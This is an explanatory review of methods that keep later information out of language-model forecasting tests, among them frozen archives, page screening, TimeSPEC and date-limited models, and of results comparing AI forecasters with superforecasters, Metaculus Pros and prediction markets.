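Later information reaches a language model mainly through its training text and its search tool. This leakage is hard to measure after the fact, so most testers try to prevent it. The table compares the main methods.

| Remedy | Blocks memory? | Blocks later search results? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore later events | Partly | No | Almost nothing |
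| Hiding names and dates | Partly | No | Loses legitimate information |
| Checking each claim the model makes | Only what it writes down | Mostly | Many extra model calls and searches |
| A frozen archive | No | Yes, if nothing later affects the ranking | Missing documents |
| Screening live web pages | No | Mostly | Loses some legitimate pages |
| A model trained only on earlier text | Yes, if the dates are right | No | A new, usually weaker model for each date |
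| Questions from after the model's cutoff | Yes, if the cutoff is right | No | Few questions, which expire |

None of these fully closes both routes, so careful tests combine an archive or a filter with questions from after the cutoff.

### Asking the model to forget

An examiner can tell a model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Without this instruction, the nine models that Li and colleagues tested had Brier scores about 0.13 better on questions they could have seen than on questions they could not. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall, but 91% on business questions and only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues think heavy news coverage makes knowledge of political and geopolitical events harder to suppress.

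Models trained to reason at length did worse at this than the others. After the instruction, their gap was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other models. When the researchers also asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet the reasoning models' explanations were slightly more likely to be free of later facts, so someone who judged compliance by reading explanations would have wrongly concluded that these models complied better. Recency may explain part of the remaining gaps, but question difficulty explains little.

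Even a gap of zero wouldn't show that a model had forgotten anything. A model that remembers an outcome can respond to the instruction by moving its answer towards 50%. This worsens its score but doesn't reproduce the forecast it would have made without that information.

Hiding names and dates, so that "Kodak" becomes "Company A", works only if the model can't recognise the case from the remaining details. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised most of the anonymised cancer trials in Fezzi's study. An examiner can remove more details, but that also removes information a forecaster could legitimately use. Someone who doesn't know which company received a loan, or in what year, can't use what they know about the company or the economy. A score on anonymised questions can therefore be too high, because the model recognised the case, or too low, because the model couldn't apply relevant knowledge.

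### Checking every claim

Zhang and colleagues turned their method for finding leaked claims into a way of preventing them, which they call TimeSPEC. The model first searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast with an explanation. A checker splits the explanation into single claims and determines when each became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again for different evidence, and the checker checks the new explanation the same way. The model then makes its final forecast from only the question and the claims that passed.

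On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, leaked claims carried 4.7% to 13.1% of the weight with ordinary date-limited search and 0.8% to 1.8% with TimeSPEC. TimeSPEC worsened Brier scores by only 0.003 to 0.015. The loss in score varied much more in three smaller tests with one model, Qwen3.5-35B. In each, 1 is a perfect score, and the percentage is the weight of leaked claims.

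| Task | Instruction only | Date-limited search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.704 (26%) | 0.724 (73%) | 0.613 (12%) |
| Estimating basketball players' salaries | 0.635 (59%) | 0.889 (62%) | 0.695 (13%) |
| Predicting US Supreme Court rulings | 0.815 (12%) | 0.835 (33%) | 0.818 (6%) |

The pandemic drove share prices in the first test, and nobody could have known about it on the as-of date of 1 December 2019. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat the fall to 0.613 as a correction. The model still did better than chance, since random rankings would score 0.5 on average. Some of that margin may come from ordinary skill at comparing companies in the same sector, and some may come from leakage that the checker missed.

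The salary result is harder to interpret. The model's estimates were off by an average of 11% of the true salary with date-limited search and about 30% with TimeSPEC. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to contract details leaking into the date-limited search, but TimeSPEC's checker may also have rejected valid evidence. For example, it treats a claim dated only "2023" as if it became public on 31 December.

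TimeSPEC also leaves the model's memory intact. A model that remembers an airline's collapse could look for old warnings about the airline's debts and give them more weight than a forecaster at the time would have. Every claim would still pass the check because the warnings were dated before the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

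### Freezing the evidence

A frozen archive contains only documents that someone collected before the outcome. The company FutureSearch has used one since *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of past questions with web pages collected in advance. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a second edition with 1,417 questions and 15 million documents, and reports that this edition can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. Differences that small are useful for comparing models only if leakage favours no model by more than 0.004.

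For the third edition, FutureSearch collected tens of thousands of pages per question before the question resolved. Agents (language models that can use tools over many steps) search these pages with an engine called RetroSearch. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that in the earlier editions RetroSearch took its ranking from Google's results at the time of the search and then dropped the pages outside the archive. Later events could therefore still affect the ranking, as RetroSearch's developers acknowledge.

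Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, avoid this with an archive that has its own search engine. Their test replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time:

1. **Collect articles.** The archive holds 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources. They come from Common Crawl, which records the date on which it copied each page, so later edits can't get in.
2. **Write questions.** A language model turns Al Jazeera articles from early 2026 into questions, worded as if nobody knew the answer yet.
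3. **Correct the dates.** Another model searches the web for the earliest date on which someone could have worked out the answer, and the researchers drop questions that were settled before 2026.
4. **Remove bad questions.** They also drop questions that models can confidently answer with searches limited to June 2025, which are too easy, and those that models can't answer even with the full web, where the recorded answer may be wrong. From more than 10,000 articles, 330 questions remain.
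5. **Isolate the agent.** It runs in a closed environment with no internet access except to the service that runs the model. It can open only articles dated up to the simulated day.
6. **Replay the days.** The agent searches, gives probabilities for up to five possible answers to a question, and then moves to the next day. The program adds that day's articles and reveals the answers to questions that have resolved.

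Correcting the dates catches errors that are easy to miss. One discarded question asked which country's measles-free status a health agency would review alongside that of the United States at a meeting in April 2026. The answer, Mexico, was already clear in November 2025, because Canada had just lost its status and only the United States and Mexico were still at risk.

The search engine in this test uses a small language model to match queries with articles. That model finished training in mid-2025, so events in 2026 can't influence how it ranks articles. Goel and colleagues built the archive after a commercial search service returned the result of an Olympic ski race despite its date limit.

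OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 24.8% of questions correctly when new articles arrived each day, and 17.9% when they didn't. But the archive has no social media, and Goel and colleagues wrote their questions with hindsight, from articles that already reported the outcomes. A full run costs about $50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 for Qwen3.6 Plus.

Another way to avoid today's search rankings is to save search results while the questions are still open. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) took 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026 and queried four search services about them every two days. They stored 131,000 results, which they can show to any forecaster later.

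They then repeated some of the queries for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Even with date limits, the results all but revealed the outcome for 43%, 60% or 92% of the questions, depending on the service. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 when given the leakiest of these results, and 0.224 when given results that Tao and colleagues had recorded beforehand.

A frozen archive makes a comparison fair, but it also keeps any gaps in the source that supplied it. Forecasters in this test can't run their own searches, because a language model chose the queries during the recording. Tao and colleagues examined the forecasts that trailed the market price by the widest margin and found that the most common cause was a public fact missing from the recorded results. The choice of service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 spread among the four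 models in the main comparison.

### Screening the live web

Wang and colleagues' test, FABench, combines an archive with live search. It has 287 questions to be answered as of 1 July 2026 and about 20 million archived news pages. For live search, a second language model reads each web page and decides whether its text was public before that date. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. When the researchers repeated 3,087 reviews at a higher reasoning effort, they found later information in only 14 of the pages that had passed.

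The reviewer doesn't receive the question or the answer. A filter that has the answer can remove evidence because it matches that answer. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) has the answer, and it withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations that was published two days before they were announced.

All eight models in FABench scored slightly better with screened web search than with the archive, by 0.3 to 1.5 points on the Brier Index. Wang and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that little later information leaked through. That is plausible, but the scores can't show whether the extra points came from leaks or from additional legitimate sources.

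Ma and colleagues' test, OracleProto, uses a stricter filter that removes even schedules of future events, speculation and doubtful pages. The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the search results, and it made mistakes, such as rejecting a page from September 2025 as too recent for a date in April 2026.

They then checked 10,000 of the results that had passed the filter and found later information in 1.37%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports a similar rate, about 1.5%, for a different set of safeguards. These rates are per search result, and a forecaster reads several. When Ma and colleagues measured how much the filter kept, seven or eight results remained per attempt. If leaks were spread evenly, about one attempt in ten would include at least one. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many would not reveal the answer, so the share of affected forecasts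 should be lower.

### Training a model that stops at a date

The most direct way to keep outcomes out of a model's memory is to train it from scratch on text written before the as-of date. *DatedGPT* and the ChronoGPT models do this. Their developers sort text by date and train one model for each year, using all the text up to the end of that year.

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff requires reliable dates for an enormous amount of text, and web pages often carry wrong ones. The later stages of training need the same care, because example answers written in 2026 can bring 2026 knowledge into a model whose main training text stops in 2015. Zhang and colleagues add that the method needs a new model for each cutoff and works only for models the researcher controls.

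Date-limited models perform reasonably well on some narrow tasks, such as the stock-return test by He, Lv and colleagues. But a hindcast with such a model measures that model's skill, and researchers usually want to know how well a much larger one forecasts. A leading model may follow an argument or weigh conflicting reports in ways that a small one can't, so it could score much better even without later information. Researchers can't close this gap by training a leading model for each past year, because each would cost about as much as the original and less text is available for earlier dates.

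Small date-limited models are more useful as parts of a test than as forecasters. For example, FutureSim uses one to rank articles, which requires matching queries with text but not forecasting.

### Using questions from after the cutoff

Without a date-limited version of a leading model, the remaining option is to ask only about events its training text can't include. Ma and colleagues let a model answer a question only if

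knowledge cutoff ≤ as-of date < resolution date

Each as-of date is one day before the question resolved. The latest cutoff listed for any model is 10 March 2026, and the earliest as-of date is 11 March.

For some models, the margin is wider than the single day it appears to be. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Ma and colleagues list 17 February 2026, almost six months after the August 2025 cutoff that Anthropic gives. Zhang and Stadie waited 30 days after each published cutoff. Tao and colleagues rank a model only on questions that opened after its release. This is the safest of these rules, because a released model can't contain information about later events unless the developer updates it without saying so.

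FutureSim leaves almost no gap between the knowledge cutoff of GPT-5.5, its highest-scoring model, and the events it tests. The published cutoff is December 2025, and 122 of the 330 questions resolved in January 2026. GPT-5.5 may have no information from after its cutoff, but if that information extended seven months past the published date, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, it would cover the whole test period.

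Examiners sometimes check whether a model already knows the outcomes by asking the questions without a search tool. Most of the models in FABench came out after its as-of date, and the best scored 55.0 on the Brier Index without search, where always answering 0.5 scores 50. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the models appears to know the outcomes. But this check would miss a good deal of recall, because a model with no forecasting skill could also score 55.0 by remembering 19% of the outcomes and answering 0.5 to the rest.

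Every set of questions eventually goes out of date, because developers train new models on text from after the as-of date and those models may know the answers. Publishing the questions with their answers makes this worse, because new training data can then include both together. FutureSearch released three editions of its test in little more than a year. By summer 2026 it was evaluating agents on the third, which has 2,386 questions according to its *evals* page.

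To compare a new model with older ones, an examiner has to run them all on a new set of questions, since scores from different sets aren't directly comparable. The examiner can do this only while the developers still offer the older models.

FutureSearch collects its documents while the questions are open, so it has to plan each edition before the events happen. FABench is easier to renew because its news archive doesn't depend on the questions, and a largely automatic process can write new questions for any date the archive covers. An earlier run for 1 March 2026 produced 532 questions. But people or programs that could see the outcomes wrote some of the questions in the July set.

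The supply of usable questions also shrinks as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs. Suppose the examiner leaves a margin of one month after the cutoff and tests a model on the day of its release. A cutoff nine months earlier leaves eight months of events to ask about, but a cutoff three months earlier leaves only two, which also limits the longest possible forecast to two months.

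Testers can wait for more usable questions, but a newer model may be released in the meantime. Li and colleagues point out that the most capable models usually have the latest training cutoffs, and so the fewest usable questions. Hindcasts therefore provide little evidence of how well the newest models forecast a year ahead.

### Training forecasters on old questions

Developers can also improve a forecaster by training it on resolved questions and rewarding accurate probabilities. The model learns the answers to those questions, so the training questions have to come before the test questions.

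Every training question must have resolved before the earliest as-of date in the test. Sorting questions by opening date isn't enough, because the answer to a question that opened in January and resolved in December contains information about December. Training on questions that resolved throughout 2025 in effect moves the model's knowledge cutoff to the end of that year, so 2025 can no longer serve as a test period.

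The model can also pick up general tendencies, such as the bias towards "no" that Zhang and Stadie's planted outcomes caused. It can learn from flaws in the questions too. Wang and colleagues report that over 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight, a set generated from news articles, contained the answer before its developers edited them. Even if every date was in the right order, a model trained on such unedited questions could learn to look for the answer in the wording, as the small model trained on Daily Oracle apparently did.

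Goel and colleagues compared versions of their agents' prompts and memory tools on OpenForesight questions from May to August 2025, then tested the result on events from 2026. They didn't train the model itself, but choosing between versions by their scores is also a way of learning from old questions, so it needs the same separation in time as training does.

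## How well do language models forecast when the outcome is unknown?

In 2024, researchers used hindcasts to argue that language models could forecast as well as people. Phan and colleagues claimed that their bot, FiveThirtyNine, beat the crowd of forecasters on Metaculus. On 177 past questions, the bot had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the crowd had 0.0952 (lower is better). But the bot's score depended on Platt scaling, a formula that corrects habitual over- or underconfidence. Without it, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Phan and colleagues didn't apply it to the crowd's forecasts. Danny Halawi, who had built a forecasting system himself, reported that the result didn't hold up on other questions. Critics also suspected that the bot's search tool had found articles written after the as-of date.

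Live results from the same year were worse. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench, the best language model scored 0.111, while the median forecast of ordinary people scored 0.107 (lower is better).

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a live test whose questions update automatically. According to Dominus, each round now has 500 questions. Half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a platform run by RAND. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with figures on armed conflict, economies, share prices and topics from Wikipedia. The overall score gives the two halves equal weight.

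Developers can submit any system, including one that searches the web or combines several models. A system joins the main ranking after 50 days. The human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved.

Systems submitted in 2026 answer different questions from the superforecasters, so the institute subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question. A negative difference means the forecaster did better than the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. A system from the company Cassi AI had a difference of −0.0220 on its own, later questions.

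### The claim of parity

The gap between language models and superforecasters narrowed within a year. Bastani and colleagues reported that in October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By January 2026, outside submissions ranked second and third, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. The superforecasters still led on 6 July with an overall Brier Index of 69.3 (higher is better), according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, whose own model was fourth with 67.7.

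Ten days later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which lists systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The other systems had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference is limited evidence of parity, because a small sample of questions can hide a real difference.

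Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named system to do so. By 11 August its Brier Index on these questions was 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. The 95% interval for Cassi's adjusted score runs from −0.0403 to −0.0055, about seven times as wide as its lead, so its higher rank could easily be luck.

There is better evidence that Cassi and the superforecasters can beat the market. No entry beats it significantly after a correction for the number of tests, but Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately because other people had singled them out before his analysis. In those tests, both beat the market price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

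Comparing published index values from different dates can be misleading. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The index includes the market's average error on all the questions so far, and that error had risen by 37%.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with a human baseline frozen in July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Experiments have found that teams of forecasters outperform individuals.

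The institute concedes the first point, warning in its announcement that the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment expects a round run the same way would have the same flaw.

Dominus tested part of the objection. Subtracting the market's score is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. He found that the average forecaster does better against the market when its price is near 50%, but correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters faced moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. His test doesn't settle whether markets have become harder to beat since 2024. If they have, Cassi's advantage over the 2026 markets is more impressive than an equal advantage over the 2024 markets.

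A reader of Bastani and colleagues' paper made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group. A group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member, so this favours the humans. Cassi's system combines several models, which makes the comparison more even.

Good Judgment also thinks the questions suit machines. One of its example market questions is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. The company adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and that nobody has checked whether the top systems mostly copy prices too. But a system that only copied prices couldn't forecast better than them. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

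Many superforecasters had expected AI to pass the baseline but did not think it would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to pass by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. Some respondents pointed out that so many systems take the test that one would eventually pass by chance.

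### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus has a fresher human baseline. In each contest, ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records, answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus picks the ten bots that do best on the other questions and takes the median of their forecasts (an average for questions about quantities). It combines the Pros' forecasts in the same way. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

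100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. At −20, the bots' probability for the actual outcome was typically about 82% of the Pros' probability, and at −1 it was about 99%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
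| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significantly different from zero |

The published series has no score against the Pros for autumn 2025. Wilson (2026) reports the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* and calls the change since spring too small to be significant.

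The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons and then nearly caught up. Better models are part of the reason, since nine of the top ten outside bot makers who answered a survey in spring 2026 had used GPT-5.4. The software around the models also improved. In early 2025, a simple Metaculus bot that gave OpenAI's o1 model some news and a short prompt won the bot contest, but in spring 2026 the best simple bot came 18th of 173.

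Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts, so the bots couldn't copy them. The Pros had the advantage of three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had the advantage of later news because they answered in the last 90 minutes. Human forecasters can also consult language models, so the contest may compare AI with people using AI.

The Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions in spring, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored 3.47 on questions about quantities and −2.51 on yes-or-no questions. The samples are small, with 99 shared questions in all.

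The Pros' lead over the bots was clearer in individual scores than in team scores. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining bots helped only up to a point, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

Bots and people also compete in the Metaculus Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. A year earlier, he had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the rankings. Even so, bots would be unlikely to take five of the top ten places if they were much worse than good human forecasters.

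### Two tests against market prices

FABench and ForecastGym, the two tests with recorded or screened evidence, produced different results on whether language models can match the market. Wang and colleagues compared eight agents with Polymarket prices on 54 questions. Six agents scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market on the Brier Index, and the best three scored above it. Tao and colleagues compared four models with the market on 144 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, and all four did significantly worse than the market. Their Brier scores at the last forecast before each event were 0.217 to 0.244, against the market's 0.176 (lower is better).

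| | FABench | ForecastGym |
|---|---|---|
| Time from forecast to deadline | 2 days to 6 months | Two weeks at most |
| Research | Agent chooses up to 100 searches and page reads | Model reads recorded search results; another model chose the queries |
| Markets | Any size, with a median trading volume of about $10,000 | A balance of quiet and busy markets, none near-certain at the start |
| Times each model forecasts a question | Once | Every two days |

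Model strength probably isn't the main reason for the difference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was tested in both, had the second-best overall score in FABench's standard setting, but its average Brier score in ForecastGym was 0.028 worse than the market's. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after ForecastGym's questions had settled, also trailed the market there, with a Brier score of 0.208.

Freedom to do research is a more likely explanation. In FABench, all eight models trailed the market by 1.8 to 10.8 points when they had no search tool. The models that read the most pages gained the most from searching. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points, while Kimi K3 read nearly seven and gained 5.8.

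ForecastGym's models couldn't look for public facts that were missing from the recorded search results. Tao and colleagues estimate that these omissions added nearly three times as much error to the worst forecasts as misreading did. For one album, the highest projection of first-week sales in the search results was 46,000. The market put the chance of more than 50,000 sales at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Traders may have been watching sales data that a text search doesn't return. More than half of the forecasts were about sports matches, where the models came within 0.004 of the market. Almost all of the gap between the models and the market came from the other questions.

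Market prices in FABench may also have been easier for models to match. A market with little trading can have a stale price, and Wang and colleagues set no minimum trading volume. For 21 of the 54 questions, they had to find a Polymarket contract on the same event, and 19 of those contracts had slightly different settlement rules. The market price was therefore sometimes a forecast of a slightly different question, which puts the market at a disadvantage.

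Traders have an advantage just before an event, when new information arrives quickly, and ForecastGym covers only that period. This can't fully explain the difference, because the market led throughout the two weeks. Hindsight may also have helped the agents in FABench, since people chose its Polymarket questions after the outcomes were known. With only 54 questions, chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

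Tao and colleagues tested whether a model that forecasts worse than the market on average can still identify when the market is wrong. They simulated a $1 bet whenever a forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points. Selling two days later lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, depending on the model. Prices tended to move away from the model's forecast. When they showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the prices, the gap between its forecasts and the market shrank by about half. Its score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

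### The same system in a hindcast and live

A fair measure of how much hindcasts overstate language models' forecasting ability would score the same system on the same questions, both before the outcomes are known and in a hindcast. ForecastGym comes close to this for one model by repeating its searches. Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast the same 60 questions from the recorded search results and from the later, date-limited ones.

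| Search results | Gemini's Brier score | Improvement over live results |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded live, from Tavily | 0.224 | |
| Collected later, from Serper | 0.194 | 0.030 |
| Collected later, from Tavily | 0.137 | 0.087 |
| Collected later, from Exa | 0.080 | 0.144 |

Google released the model before the questions opened, so it can't have remembered the answers. The improvement with Serper wasn't significant, but the other two improvements were. The two sets of Tavily results give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same search service. Gemini's error was 39% lower with the later set. Someone who saw only the hindcast scores with Tavily or Exa would have concluded that Gemini was far ahead of the market, which scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 questions.

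Gemini made both sets of forecasts after the events, so this isn't quite a comparison with a live test. It measures the effect of leaked search results but not the effect of memory, which would widen the gap for a model trained after the events. It also covers one model and one two-week period.

AIA Forecaster, a system that Alur and colleagues described in 2025, had a Brier score of 0.108 in a hindcast on two rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. It scored 0.100 in a live test on different questions, drawn from 64 markets. Those questions may have been easier, so the lower score doesn't show that the system forecast better live. Its developers also said that 64 markets were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market consensus's.

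A gain in development can disappear in live use. Metaculus used a program to improve the prompt for a GPT-4.1 bot, judging each version by how closely its forecasts agreed with the crowd's. The chosen prompt beat the original on that measure, but in the live contest in autumn 2025 it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. The new prompt then came seventh among Metaculus's 65 bots in spring 2026, so its poor autumn result may have been partly bad luck.

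### Language models on AI progress

Todd found that human forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. It's unclear whether language models do the same, because the main results of these four tests don't separate out questions about AI. ForecastBench's dataset questions are about conflicts, economies and share prices rather than AI benchmarks. Metaculus does include questions about AI, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026, but it breaks down its scores by question format rather than topic.

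FABench comes closest, with 27 technology questions, some of them about AI releases. Searching the web and the news archive raised the models' average score on technology by 6.3 points, more than in any other subject. Searching the archive alone raised it by 3.5 points. One of the questions on which web search helped most consistently was whether the Chinese company Moonshot would release its Kimi K3 model by the end of July 2026, which it did. Company announcements, which a news archive may not contain, often settle such questions. Scoring well on them therefore depends on finding a company's plans, which is a different skill from predicting how capable AI will be.

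Some of these questions can also reveal their answers to the models being tested. Wang and colleagues asked Kimi K3 about its own release. One of their example questions is "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?", and two GPT-6 models were among the forecasters. A model that recognises its own name can infer that it was released. The software that ran the GPT-6 models also gave them the date of the run, which would help them guess that the release happened on time. Limiting search results by date cannot prevent this.

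Language models may underestimate AI progress because, without search, they start from benchmark scores that are months out of date. In FABench, models made a similar error in another field. Without search, they gave a 60% to 83% chance that South Korea's central bank would keep its interest rate unchanged, because it had done so many times in a row. With search, they found signs that the bank would raise the rate, which it did, and none gave more than a 30% chance of no change.

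Prompts can push forecasts in the same direction. The standard Metaculus prompt for yes-or-no questions advises putting extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible for most questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved "no", but bad for forecasting a benchmark whose top score doubles in a year. The size of the prompt's effect on forecasts of AI progress is unknown.

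Live scores also come from short-range questions. The spring questions on Metaculus resolved within about five months, and FABench's longest deadline was six months away, while many forecasts of AI progress extend years ahead. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters equal to or better than top humans on ordinary questions, but thinks researchers still need to learn how the forecasters' accuracy declines on other kinds. One of his examples is conditional questions, about how one event would change the chances of another. Forecasts of AI progress are often conditional, such as estimates of how much sooner a milestone would arrive if AI took over part of the research.
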